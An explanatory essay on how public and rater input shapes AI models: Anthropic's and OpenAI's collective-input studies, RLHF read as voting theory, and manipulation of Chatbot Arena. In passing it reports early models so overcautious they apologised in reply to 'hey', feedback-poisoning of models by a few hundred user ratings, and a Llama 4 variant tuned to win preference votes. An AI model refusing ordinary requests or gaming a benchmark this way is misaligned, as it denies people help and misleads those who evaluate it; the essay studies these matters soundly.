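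Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers took only people who knew something about generative AI, because others had been confused in pilot tests and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But people had to say they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, which is a stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT.

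Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each (the paper's figure of 34 doesn't match its totals).

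The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed those that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left only 275. Some of these removals were debatable. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That made sense for a chatbot in 2023, but a model that can send email could report a crime, and people might well disagree about whether it should.

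Staff then ranked the statements by a score for agreement across groups of participants. They went down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged overlapping statements and reworded the rest as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The result had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's version, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

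Constitutional AI draws principles from the list during training, so without merging, an idea that appeared five times would have had more influence than one that appeared once. Staff merged duplicates, which made it pointless to submit the same idea many times, whereas each extra party in the Australian networks could bring in more votes. Staff were not sure that merging was right, because keeping duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better.

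### How Polis scores agreement

The score is called group-aware consensus. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, define it in two steps. For each group of participants, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

estimate = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

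If two groups of 100 people vote on a statement and 80 people in each group agree, each group's estimate is 81/102, or 0.794, and the score is 0.63. If ten more people then join and all disagree, the new score depends on how the software groups them.

| How the software groups the voters | Score |
|---|---|
| Two groups of 100, with 80 agreeing in each | 0.63 |
| The same two groups, and the ten opponents in a third | 0.05 |
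| The ten opponents inside one of the two large groups | 0.57 |

The ten barely affect the score as part of a large group, but if they form their own group, its estimate is 1/12, and multiplying by that cuts the score to a twelfth.

The software assigns people to groups rather than letting them choose. It fills in each person's missing votes with the average vote on that statement, then uses the completed table to place everyone on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. It tries dividing the map into two, three, four or five clusters and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly. Ten people who agreed to oppose one statement, but otherwise voted as they liked, would stay in their usual groups. To form their own group, they would have to vote alike, and differently from everyone else, on many statements, and misreport their views on some of them. Even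 then, the software might not treat so few people as a separate group. It found just two groups among Anthropic's participants.

The groups would also be hard to predict precisely. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found, using data from 119 Polis conversations, that the votes alone are not enough to reproduce the groups the software reported, because the software builds each new grouping on the previous one. This makes the result harder to manipulate, but also harder to check.

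If Polis treated a small group, such as ten people, as a separate opinion group, its members could block other people's statements but could not get their own adopted, because a statement needs support in every group. Votes for one statement also never pass to another, whereas a micro-party under group voting tickets won by adding other parties' votes to its own.

Opponents may be able to block a statement without forming a separate group if its score is near the cut-off, which was 0.723 in Anthropic's case. With two groups, that means roughly 85 per cent agreement in each. Suppose 100 people in one group and 50 in the other have voted on a statement, and 90 per cent of each agree. The score is 0.79. If five more people in the smaller group vote against the statement, its score falls to 0.720 and it is excluded. A statement that starts about as far below the cut-off as this one started above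 it, with 90 of 100 agreeing in the first group and 37 of 50 in the second, would need 22 more supporters in the smaller group to be included.

These numbers are invented but realistic, since the 275 statements averaged at most about 139 votes each. The five opponents would still have to see the statement, which Polis shows among many others in a semi-random order. Staff took the top 95 ideas rather than every idea above a fixed score, so removing one would have let in the next on the list, and the opponents couldn't tell which idea that would be.

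The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score requires much more than a majority, but it protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. The ten opponents in the example had almost no influence when counted with everyone else.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object that the score relies on a single division into groups and ignores how large each group is. They compare two statements, each supported by 60 out of 100 people, who are divided into groups of 70 and 30. If 60 per cent of each group agree with a statement, its score (without the added 1 and 2) is 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group agrees but only 30 people in the larger one do, the score rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group is against the statement. They propose averaging over many divisions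 instead, using each statement in turn to separate those who agree with it from those who don't. Their measures also held up better when votes were missing. Averaging would presumably make it less useful for a few people to form a group of their own, since that would be only one division among many.

The high cut-off left out the questions people disagreed about most. Participants wrote one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution took no side. Participants also didn't decide what the model should do when two adopted principles conflict, which Huang and colleagues left to the model. People have the strongest reason to vote strategically on contested questions, and this process mostly left those unanswered.

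### What the public's constitution changed

Anthropic trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The one trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and race. Its answers to political survey questions matched Americans' answers slightly less well, whatever their politics, probably because it refused to give an opinion more often. It was more likely to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while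 the other model declined to answer.

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report a small, barely statistically significant difference in harmlessness, but Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference.

Some of the staff's technical choices mattered at least as much as the principles. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their earlier harmful responses. Staff had to reduce the weight of the harmlessness training data, because changing the list of principles would not have fixed this. They also trained both models on the same prompts. They later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of those prompts. Participants could therefore win a vote on a principle without much affecting the model.

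Anthropic had no obligation to use the public's constitution in its products. A participant who manipulated the vote would have changed only a small research model, while preference deals won Ricky Muir a seat in the Australian Senate.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compares it with the views of about 1,000 people the company recruited in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English.

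OpenAI asked participants to rank answers to prompts rather than vote on principles. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a model, such as politics or sexual content. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI had chosen the prompts in advance and used models to generate all the answers, three of which were meant to represent different opinions. Participants could also suggest criteria for a good answer.

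A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it read the document. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec's text. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

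OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce these disagreements. In one approach, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. In another, a model drafted proposals and tested which ones brought the Model Spec closer to people's rankings. Internal reviewers then weighed what participants wanted against safety policy, practical limits and risks that rankings of individual answers could not reveal, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion.

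OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Some proposals clarified ambiguous wording, and others would have changed a principle. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an AI news report, mentions new guidelines on political content. The more authority a rule had in the Model Spec, the less likely OpenAI was to change it in response to public input. OpenAI also did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

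Participants trying to influence the Model Spec by voting strategically would have had to guess which disagreements OpenAI would notice, what rule it would infer from them and whether its reviewers would accept that rule. These steps protect against gaming, but they also limit the influence of people who answer honestly.

### Exaggerated ratings, means and medians

In January 2026 OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset from the same study. After ranking the answers to a prompt, people rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). For example, one criterion for a question about universal basic income was that the model should present arguments on both sides. People could also write and rate their own criteria.

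Ratings on a scale encourage exaggeration in a way that Polis votes do not. Conitzer and colleagues compare the mean and the median to show how the choice of aggregation rule affects this. Suppose five people honestly rate a criterion 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and each wants the group's figure to be as close as possible to their own. The mean is 4.6. The person who thinks 2 is right can report −10 instead, which lowers the mean to 2.2. The person at 8 can push it back up by reporting 10. Before long, the ratings reflect exaggeration more than people's actual opinions.

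The median, the middle rating when the ratings are put in order, is 4. It stays at 4 if the first person reports −10 or the last reports 10. The first person can move it only by reporting something above 4, which pushes it further from their true rating of 2. Choosing the middle voter's favourite is safe from misreporting for the same reason when the options lie along a line.

However, adding participants can shift a median. If the person at 8 brings two friends who also report 8, the median rises to 6, so it still matters who chooses the participants.

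In the full version of CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues weight each criterion by its mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion a mean rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that someone writes in is rated only by that person, so a single rating of 10 gives it the same weight. Using medians would not change this, since the median of a single rating is that rating. On Polis, by contrast, other participants vote on each new statement that passes moderation.

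OpenAI also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. It used models and human reviewers to merge overlapping criteria and pick those with the highest average ratings. This may filter out some eccentric criteria, but a criterion with a single rating of 10 would still rank high.

The ratings seem to carry information. In a follow-up study, 982 people, about 30 per cent of them new to the project, ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different CoVal scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of the pairs. These results make it unlikely that people were rating at random, but they don't rule out exaggeration, because exaggerating changes the size of a rating and not its direction.

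### Is there evidence of coordinated voting?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports coordinated voting in its account of these exercises, but neither seems to have tested for it, so this is only weak evidence that none took place. Anthropic did remove some "invalid participants" from the raw data, a term that could mean many things.

There are better reasons to think participants didn't coordinate their votes. The organisers recruited people individually, and participants had no obvious way to find one another. Anyone who tried to organise the others would have had little to gain, since neither company had promised to adopt the result.

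An organised group could join an open Polis conversation far more easily than one with participants chosen by a survey company, because anyone with the link may be able to take part. Gelauff's largest example, a 2018 consultation by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, had 33,547 participants. Gelauff had data for 271 conversations and left out two because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. Those concerns could have been about repeated or automated voting rather than an organised campaign, so the exclusions do not establish that coordination occurred.

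Scores that reward agreement between opposing groups can be manipulated. The social network X uses a different algorithm to decide which fact-checking notes to display. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming Consensus* that a few accounts could fake such agreement on X by first building up voting records on opposite sides. X has since added defences.

Supporters of a statement could conceivably use a similar trick on Polis. They would split up, vote like members of different groups on the other statements, and then all agree with the one they wanted to promote. This would take more people than blocking a statement, and they would have to misreport their views on many other statements.

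### How the companies use public input in 2026

OpenAI's employees still decide what goes into the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). Public feedback is one source of proposals, along with new safety policies, new products and problems that staff find in testing. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback since the first version in 2024, but the public has no binding vote.

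In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, many more people than took part in its 2023 exercise. It plans to repeat the survey regularly. Anthropic asked respondents about their hopes and fears for AI and what they wanted from government and industry but, unlike in 2023, did not ask them to write or vote on principles for a model. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43 per cent.

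## Ratings used to train AI models: strategic raters and near-duplicate answers

Developers also learn what people want from a model by showing them two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model on many such comparisons by human raters, much as Anthropic uses a model's choices in Constitutional AI.

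The reward model has to combine raters' conflicting choices into a single score for each answer, much as an election combines votes into a result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on voting and machine learning, describes the formula used in training as a "hidden ballot box".

### From comparisons to scores

The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, converts scores into predictions about raters:

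chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50 per cent. If A is one point ahead, it is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The formula treats disagreement as random noise around one shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters hold different opinions, the scores in an idealised case put answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Under this rule, each voter's ranking gives an option one point for every option below it, and the option with the most points wins. An answer's Borda score therefore depends on how often, on average, raters prefer it to each of the other answers.

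Suppose the current scores predict that A will win 50 per cent of its comparisons, but raters chose it in 60 per cent. Raising A's score would improve the fit, so the fitting finishes only when every answer's predicted win rate matches its actual win rate. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank answers by how often they won. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

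The idealised case requires comparisons between every pair of answers, enough raters to know what share prefers each answer, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models learn from a small sample of comparisons and score every answer with the same network. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model limited in this way can rank one answer above a second even when every rater prefers the second.

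Many developers also replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This produces a different rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The Borda count therefore only approximates what happens in practice, but it makes two weaknesses of RLHF easier to see.

### Near-duplicate answers

In voting theory, two options are clones if no voter ranks a third option between them. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding a clone should never help or hurt the other options. Conitzer and colleagues note that the Borda count "badly violates" this principle.

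Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. With only these two answers, A wins by 55 points to 45. Now add B', a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below it.

| Raters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A, B, B' | 110 | 55 | 0 |
| 45 | B, B', A | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | | 110 | 145 | 45 |

B now wins because it always beats the copy, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons puts B about half a point above A, so the reward model would predict that 63 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do.

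A's supporters could respond by adding a slightly worse copy of A, which would put A back in front by 210 points to 190. A second copy of B would then give B the lead again, by 290 to 265.

STV with one seat resists clones. In the example, B' has no first preferences and A wins immediately with 55 votes. If A's supporters were split between A and a copy, with 30 for A and 25 for the copy, the copy would be eliminated after B' and its 25 ballots would pass to A. A would still win by 55 to 45. Ballots pass from one clone to the other because no voter ranks anything between them.

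The Australian micro-parties did not exploit cloning in this sense. Many of them were very different from one another, and an extra party helped its allies only through the ballots it attracted. B' attracts no first preferences, so under STV it would have been useless to an organiser like Glenn Druery. In the Borda count, B' decides the result because B earns extra points for being ranked above it.

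Raters also usually don't choose which answers they compare. A model writes the answers, and Halpern and colleagues point out that models tend to give the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Near-duplicates can therefore get into the data without anyone trying to manipulate it.

Accidental copies may do less damage than B' did. If raters can't tell B from B' and choose between them at random, each gets 95 points and A still wins with 110. But with three or more distinct answers, even an exact copy can change the winner. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer X to Y, 50 prefer X to Z, and 65 prefer Y to Z. X leads Y by 110 wins to 105, with Z last. If the dataset also contains a copy of Z, comparisons with Z count twice. Y beats Z more often than X does, so Y overtakes X by 170 wins to 160.

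In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard method has this problem and demonstrated it in a small experiment. They had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave the highest scores to descriptions that mentioned romance. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, the highest scores went to those that mentioned art.

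They remedy this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset. They represent each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset.

For example, suppose three answers sit at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9,1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the copy and the original share the remaining 0.42. In the example with X, Y and Z, if Z and its copy each get half of Z's old weight, X leads Y by 110 to 105 again. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic roughly the same score with and without the copies.

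The result depends on how the developer measures similarity, which requires choosing how to turn text into points, how to measure the distance between them, and how much of the space to count as possible answers. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers then have to decide what counts as close instead of finding duplicates. A poor choice could treat "this drug is safe for children" and "this drug is not safe for children" as near-duplicates because they differ by one word.

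The weights would not reliably have kept A ahead of B after B' was added, either. Procaccia and colleagues assume that raters choose almost at random between two nearly identical answers, but in that example everyone preferred B to its copy. If B and B' split B's old weight equally, B still finishes ahead of A. A cheater could try adding copies with a small flaw that every rater would notice.

It is unclear how often any of this happens in real training data. Procaccia and colleagues say their experiment does not show how common near-duplicates are, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall so neatly into three topics. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, but in practice raters may see each answer only once. They suggest grouping similar answers first, so that each group appears in more comparisons.

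### Raters who misreport

Raters can also change a Borda result by lying. With B' added, B leads A by 145 points to 110. If 36 of A's 55 supporters claim to prefer B' to B, B drops to 109 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as one would expect from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Some newer methods estimate each rater's preferences separately, including how much the rater cares about each feature of an answer, before combining them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters can manipulate two of these methods. One chooses the answers that give raters the most total satisfaction, and the other tries to do as well as possible for the least satisfied rater.

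In their example, one rater cares only about a first feature and the other only about a second. Answer *a* scores 1/2 on both features, while answer *b* scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. Total satisfaction is 1 with *a* and 3/4 with *b*, so the first method chooses *a*. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature exactly as much as the other rater likes it, their opinions of that feature cancel out. Only the first feature then counts, so the method chooses *b*. The lying rater's satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the honest rater's falls from 1/2 to 0.

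A single rater can do much more damage by pretending to care about something that matters to nobody. This example adapts Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction, with invented details. Ten raters care only about accuracy, and an eleventh cares only about British spelling. They compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one that contains one British spelling and is laid out as a table.

Exaggerating the preference for British spelling would not help the eleventh rater, because the inaccurate answer has too little of it to change the result. So this rater claims to care more about tables than the other ten together care about accuracy. The method then chooses the answer with the table, which has one British spelling for the eleventh rater and nothing the other ten wanted.

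The trick works because the method lets one person report a preference as strong as those of ten others combined. A rater could appear to have such a strong preference by choosing the table every time, since consistent choices count as strong preferences under the Bradley–Terry formula. Scaling everyone's reported preferences to the same overall strength would stop this trick.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction, where *k* is the number of raters.

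The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem with one feature for each candidate. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, and Gibbard's results show that only crude voting rules, such as dictatorships, are strategyproof.

An example with ten raters shows why a dictatorship does so badly. The dictator, who always gets their way, slightly prefers answer *a* to answer *b*, while the other nine like *b* best and *a* least. Choosing *a* gives a total satisfaction of about 1, and choosing *b* would give nearly 10. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how much a strategyproof method would lose with ordinary raters.

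To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions, estimate each rater's preferences separately, and take the median strength of preference for each feature. In the table example, ten of the eleven raters give tables no weight, so the median is zero and the lie has no effect. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method selects the behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible values.

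The guarantee needs several conditions:

- Each rater's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows.
- The model must be able to vary each feature independently. If greater accuracy always made answers longer, for example, a rater might gain by lying about length to influence accuracy.
- Each rater must make enough comparisons, covering the whole range of ways the model might behave.

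Even then the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can let a rater gain slightly by lying. Halving the limit on that gain takes four times as many comparisons from each rater.

The median also ignores any feature that fewer than half of the raters care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their method approaches the best overall result as the number of raters and comparisons grows, but their proof relies on the median being close to the average, which may not be true of a feature that matters a great deal to a minority. The method's guarantee against strategic rating also covers only one rater acting alone, whereas preference deals always involved several parties.

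Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices without recording who made them, and it may be less vulnerable than these results suggest. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved that it becomes strategyproof under certain conditions. Satisfaction must again be a weighted sum of known features, and the comparisons in training must resemble the choices the model will face in use. Raters must also always pick the answer they prefer, so that their choices don't show how strong their preferences are.

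Under these conditions, the trained model has the same effect on average as picking a rater at random for each choice and doing what that rater would do. By lying, a rater only makes the model more likely to give an answer they like less.

This differs from the Borda example, where lying helped A's supporters, because the developer uses the scores differently. In the Borda example, the answer with the highest score wins, so a small change in points can change the winner. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a model that sometimes gives the less popular answer, roughly in proportion to its support. Real training can fall anywhere between the two. Halpern and colleagues warn that the harder a developer pushes a model towards high scores, the more a small gap in score between two answers matters.

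A drawback of following random raters is that it ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If the chatbot learns from their ratings, it will mention the grant less often, which helps most users a little and harms poorer students a lot.

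Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss from such conflicts has no upper limit in theory. But the random-rater method lost only a limited part of the best possible total when they tried it on data from real people, including 2,387 who had compared chatbot answers.

### How likely raters are to organise

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport their preferences to spread political narratives they favour. They support this possibility with proofs rather than with cases of raters who did it.

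Most raters are poorly placed to rate strategically. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes them as paid workers in managed systems, often crowdworkers or contractors. They have no obvious shared cause, and they seldom know how the company will combine their choices or what other raters have said. For A to win in the Borda example, 36 people would have to know that B was ahead because of a copy and all misreport their preferences in the same way.

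Conitzer and colleagues agree that people may have less incentive to lie when they don't know the rule or how others voted. But they add that developers often can't guarantee such ignorance, just as they can't rely on secrecy to keep a computer secure. Druery's career supports this, since he made a living from understanding a vote count that most voters didn't understand.

Companies also choose their raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI hired people to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI counted it against applicants if they agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. Once hired, raters could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room, where they could also talk to one another in view of their employer.

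This screening makes it harder for an organised group to get in, because its members would have to imitate the researchers' opinions during the tests. It also makes the raters' choices partly reflect what the company already thought. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A company that selects and instructs its raters this way has far more influence over the result than any one rater could gain by lying.

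Raters can distort the scores even when they answer honestly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that working conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction. There is firmer evidence that some raters contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that in two datasets these inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A strategyproof method would not fix this, because these raters aren't lying and may have no settled opinion to report.

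Two other papers from 2026 study coordinated groups in related settings. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far several groups can steer a model by changing the data they supply. Its results account for the groups' sizes and how well their goals match, much like the situation of allied micro-parties. But the results concern models that sort items into categories, not reward models.

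*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies people who assess finished models. In its simulations, a payment scheme gives very little to anyone whose assessment is far from the median of their batch. This discourages lone liars, but a coordinated group can pull the median towards its false reports and get paid for being close to it. One person with many accounts could do the same.

Ordinary users are a more plausible source of organised ratings than paid staff. Some developers train models on feedback users give while chatting, and users don't have to pass a hiring test. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports experiments in which a few hundred user ratings changed how a model behaved towards everyone else, even when other users gave honest feedback.

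## Strategic behaviour on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models

Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises had little to gain from gaming them, and the same is true of most paid raters. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can vote, and AI companies care a great deal about the result. Visitors vote on which of two answers is better rather than on which values a model should hold, but the site is still useful here because it shows what companies do when voting is open and a high rank is worth money.

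Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to a company called Arena (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

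Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. It puts the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of their contests, and a model 17 points ahead should win about 52 per cent. Small leads can still matter commercially. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

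### Testing many versions and publishing one

Companies can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under invented names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) looked for these variants in contests they collected between January and March 2025. They attributed 27 to Meta, all from shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Adding the site's separate ranking for models that interpret images brought Meta's total to 43. A company could see how each variant scored, publish one and withdraw the rest.

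Publishing only the best score from several variants of a model overstates its quality, even if the variants are identical. Suppose a model deserves a score of 1,200, but each test is equally likely to come out 20 points too high or 20 points too low. If the company enters several copies and publishes the best score, that score will probably be 1,220.

| Copies tested | Chance that at least one scores 1,220 | Average published score |
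|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,200 |
| 2 | 75% | 1,210 |
| 5 | 97% | 1,219 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1,220 |

Suppose a rival model deserves a score of 1,210 and is entered only once, so it scores either 1,230 or 1,190. If the first company also enters once, it finishes ahead of this better model a quarter of the time. If it enters five copies, it finishes ahead 48 per cent of the time.

This is strategic nomination, because the company changes the result by adding entrants while every visitor votes honestly. Each of Meta's variants was a separate try at a high score, and the company could drop the failures before the public saw them. Unlike the front parties in New South Wales, which collected votes and passed them on, the variants passed no votes to one another.

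Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models landed between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

They also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but reported it inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while the fuller account gives about 50 points for 20. The two figures can't both come from the same simulation, since testing more variants never lowers the expected best score.

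Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ, and that they had chosen this figure arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which it said would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

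Arena is right about the noise, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from it. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95 per cent margins, luck alone would put the best of 27 identical entries about 20 points too high on average. That is well short of 100 points, but more than the gap in which four other models ranked.

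The two sides also measured different things. Arena's figure of 11 points covers only the gain from luck. The simulation by Singh and colleagues also included the gain from finding a better model, because some of its variants really were better than others. Arena doesn't object to this second kind of gain, since it thinks a test should help companies find their best model. How much Meta gained from either is unknown, because Singh and colleagues had no access to its private scores.

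A variant can also win more votes without being better at much else. Meta's published entry was an "experimental" version of Llama 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators also added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change their policies.

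Private variants also give developers more data. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, their share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. They also found that raising Arena data from zero to 70 per cent of the training mix increased a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions resembling those on the site. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

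The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from universities and concluded that Arena had told only some companies about the option. Arena said anyone could test as many variants as the site had room for, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests the old policy had not made this clear.

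### Rigging the votes

A company or a supporter could also cast dishonest votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. A few hundred new votes, less than 0.1 per cent of the total, were enough to improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, about 27,000 rigged votes lifted a model 15 places, compared with one place for the same number of ordinary votes.

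A small number of votes can matter because Arena calculates all the scores together, so each vote slightly shifts the whole ranking. Someone trying to rig the ranking also has to recognise which models wrote the anonymous answers, which Min and colleagues found was feasible.

They tested three kinds of defence:

- Suspending accounts that keep casting the same vote removed about 80 per cent of the gain from one of the crudest forms of rigging.
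- A statistical test for accounts that vote unlike other people caught several forms of rigging, but a careful cheat could usually evade it and keep most of the gain.
- Discarding votes that go against the models' past results also works when a cheat has many accounts. It cut the gain from the best methods from around ten places to six or seven. It would also discard some honest votes, since a weaker model sometimes does give the better answer.

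The models in these tests started at about 92nd place on average, and models near the top may be harder to move. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations on about 100,000 votes in *Leaderboard Hacking*. They found that the models in second to fourth place were harder to move, while strategic voting could lift lower-ranked models by up to 20 places. But they allowed up to 10,000 strategic votes, a tenth of their data. The real site had more than 10 million votes by June 2026, so manipulating its ranking would probably take many more strategic votes.

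Fleisig and colleagues also tested strategic nomination with other companies' models. Because the scores behave roughly like a Borda count, adding copies of a suitable third model can help one model overtake another. Adding ten copies usually moved the favoured model up one to seven places, but one model rose from 19th to fourth. Choosing prompts that suited a model also helped it, even if people then voted honestly. Combining all these methods lifted one model 45 places.

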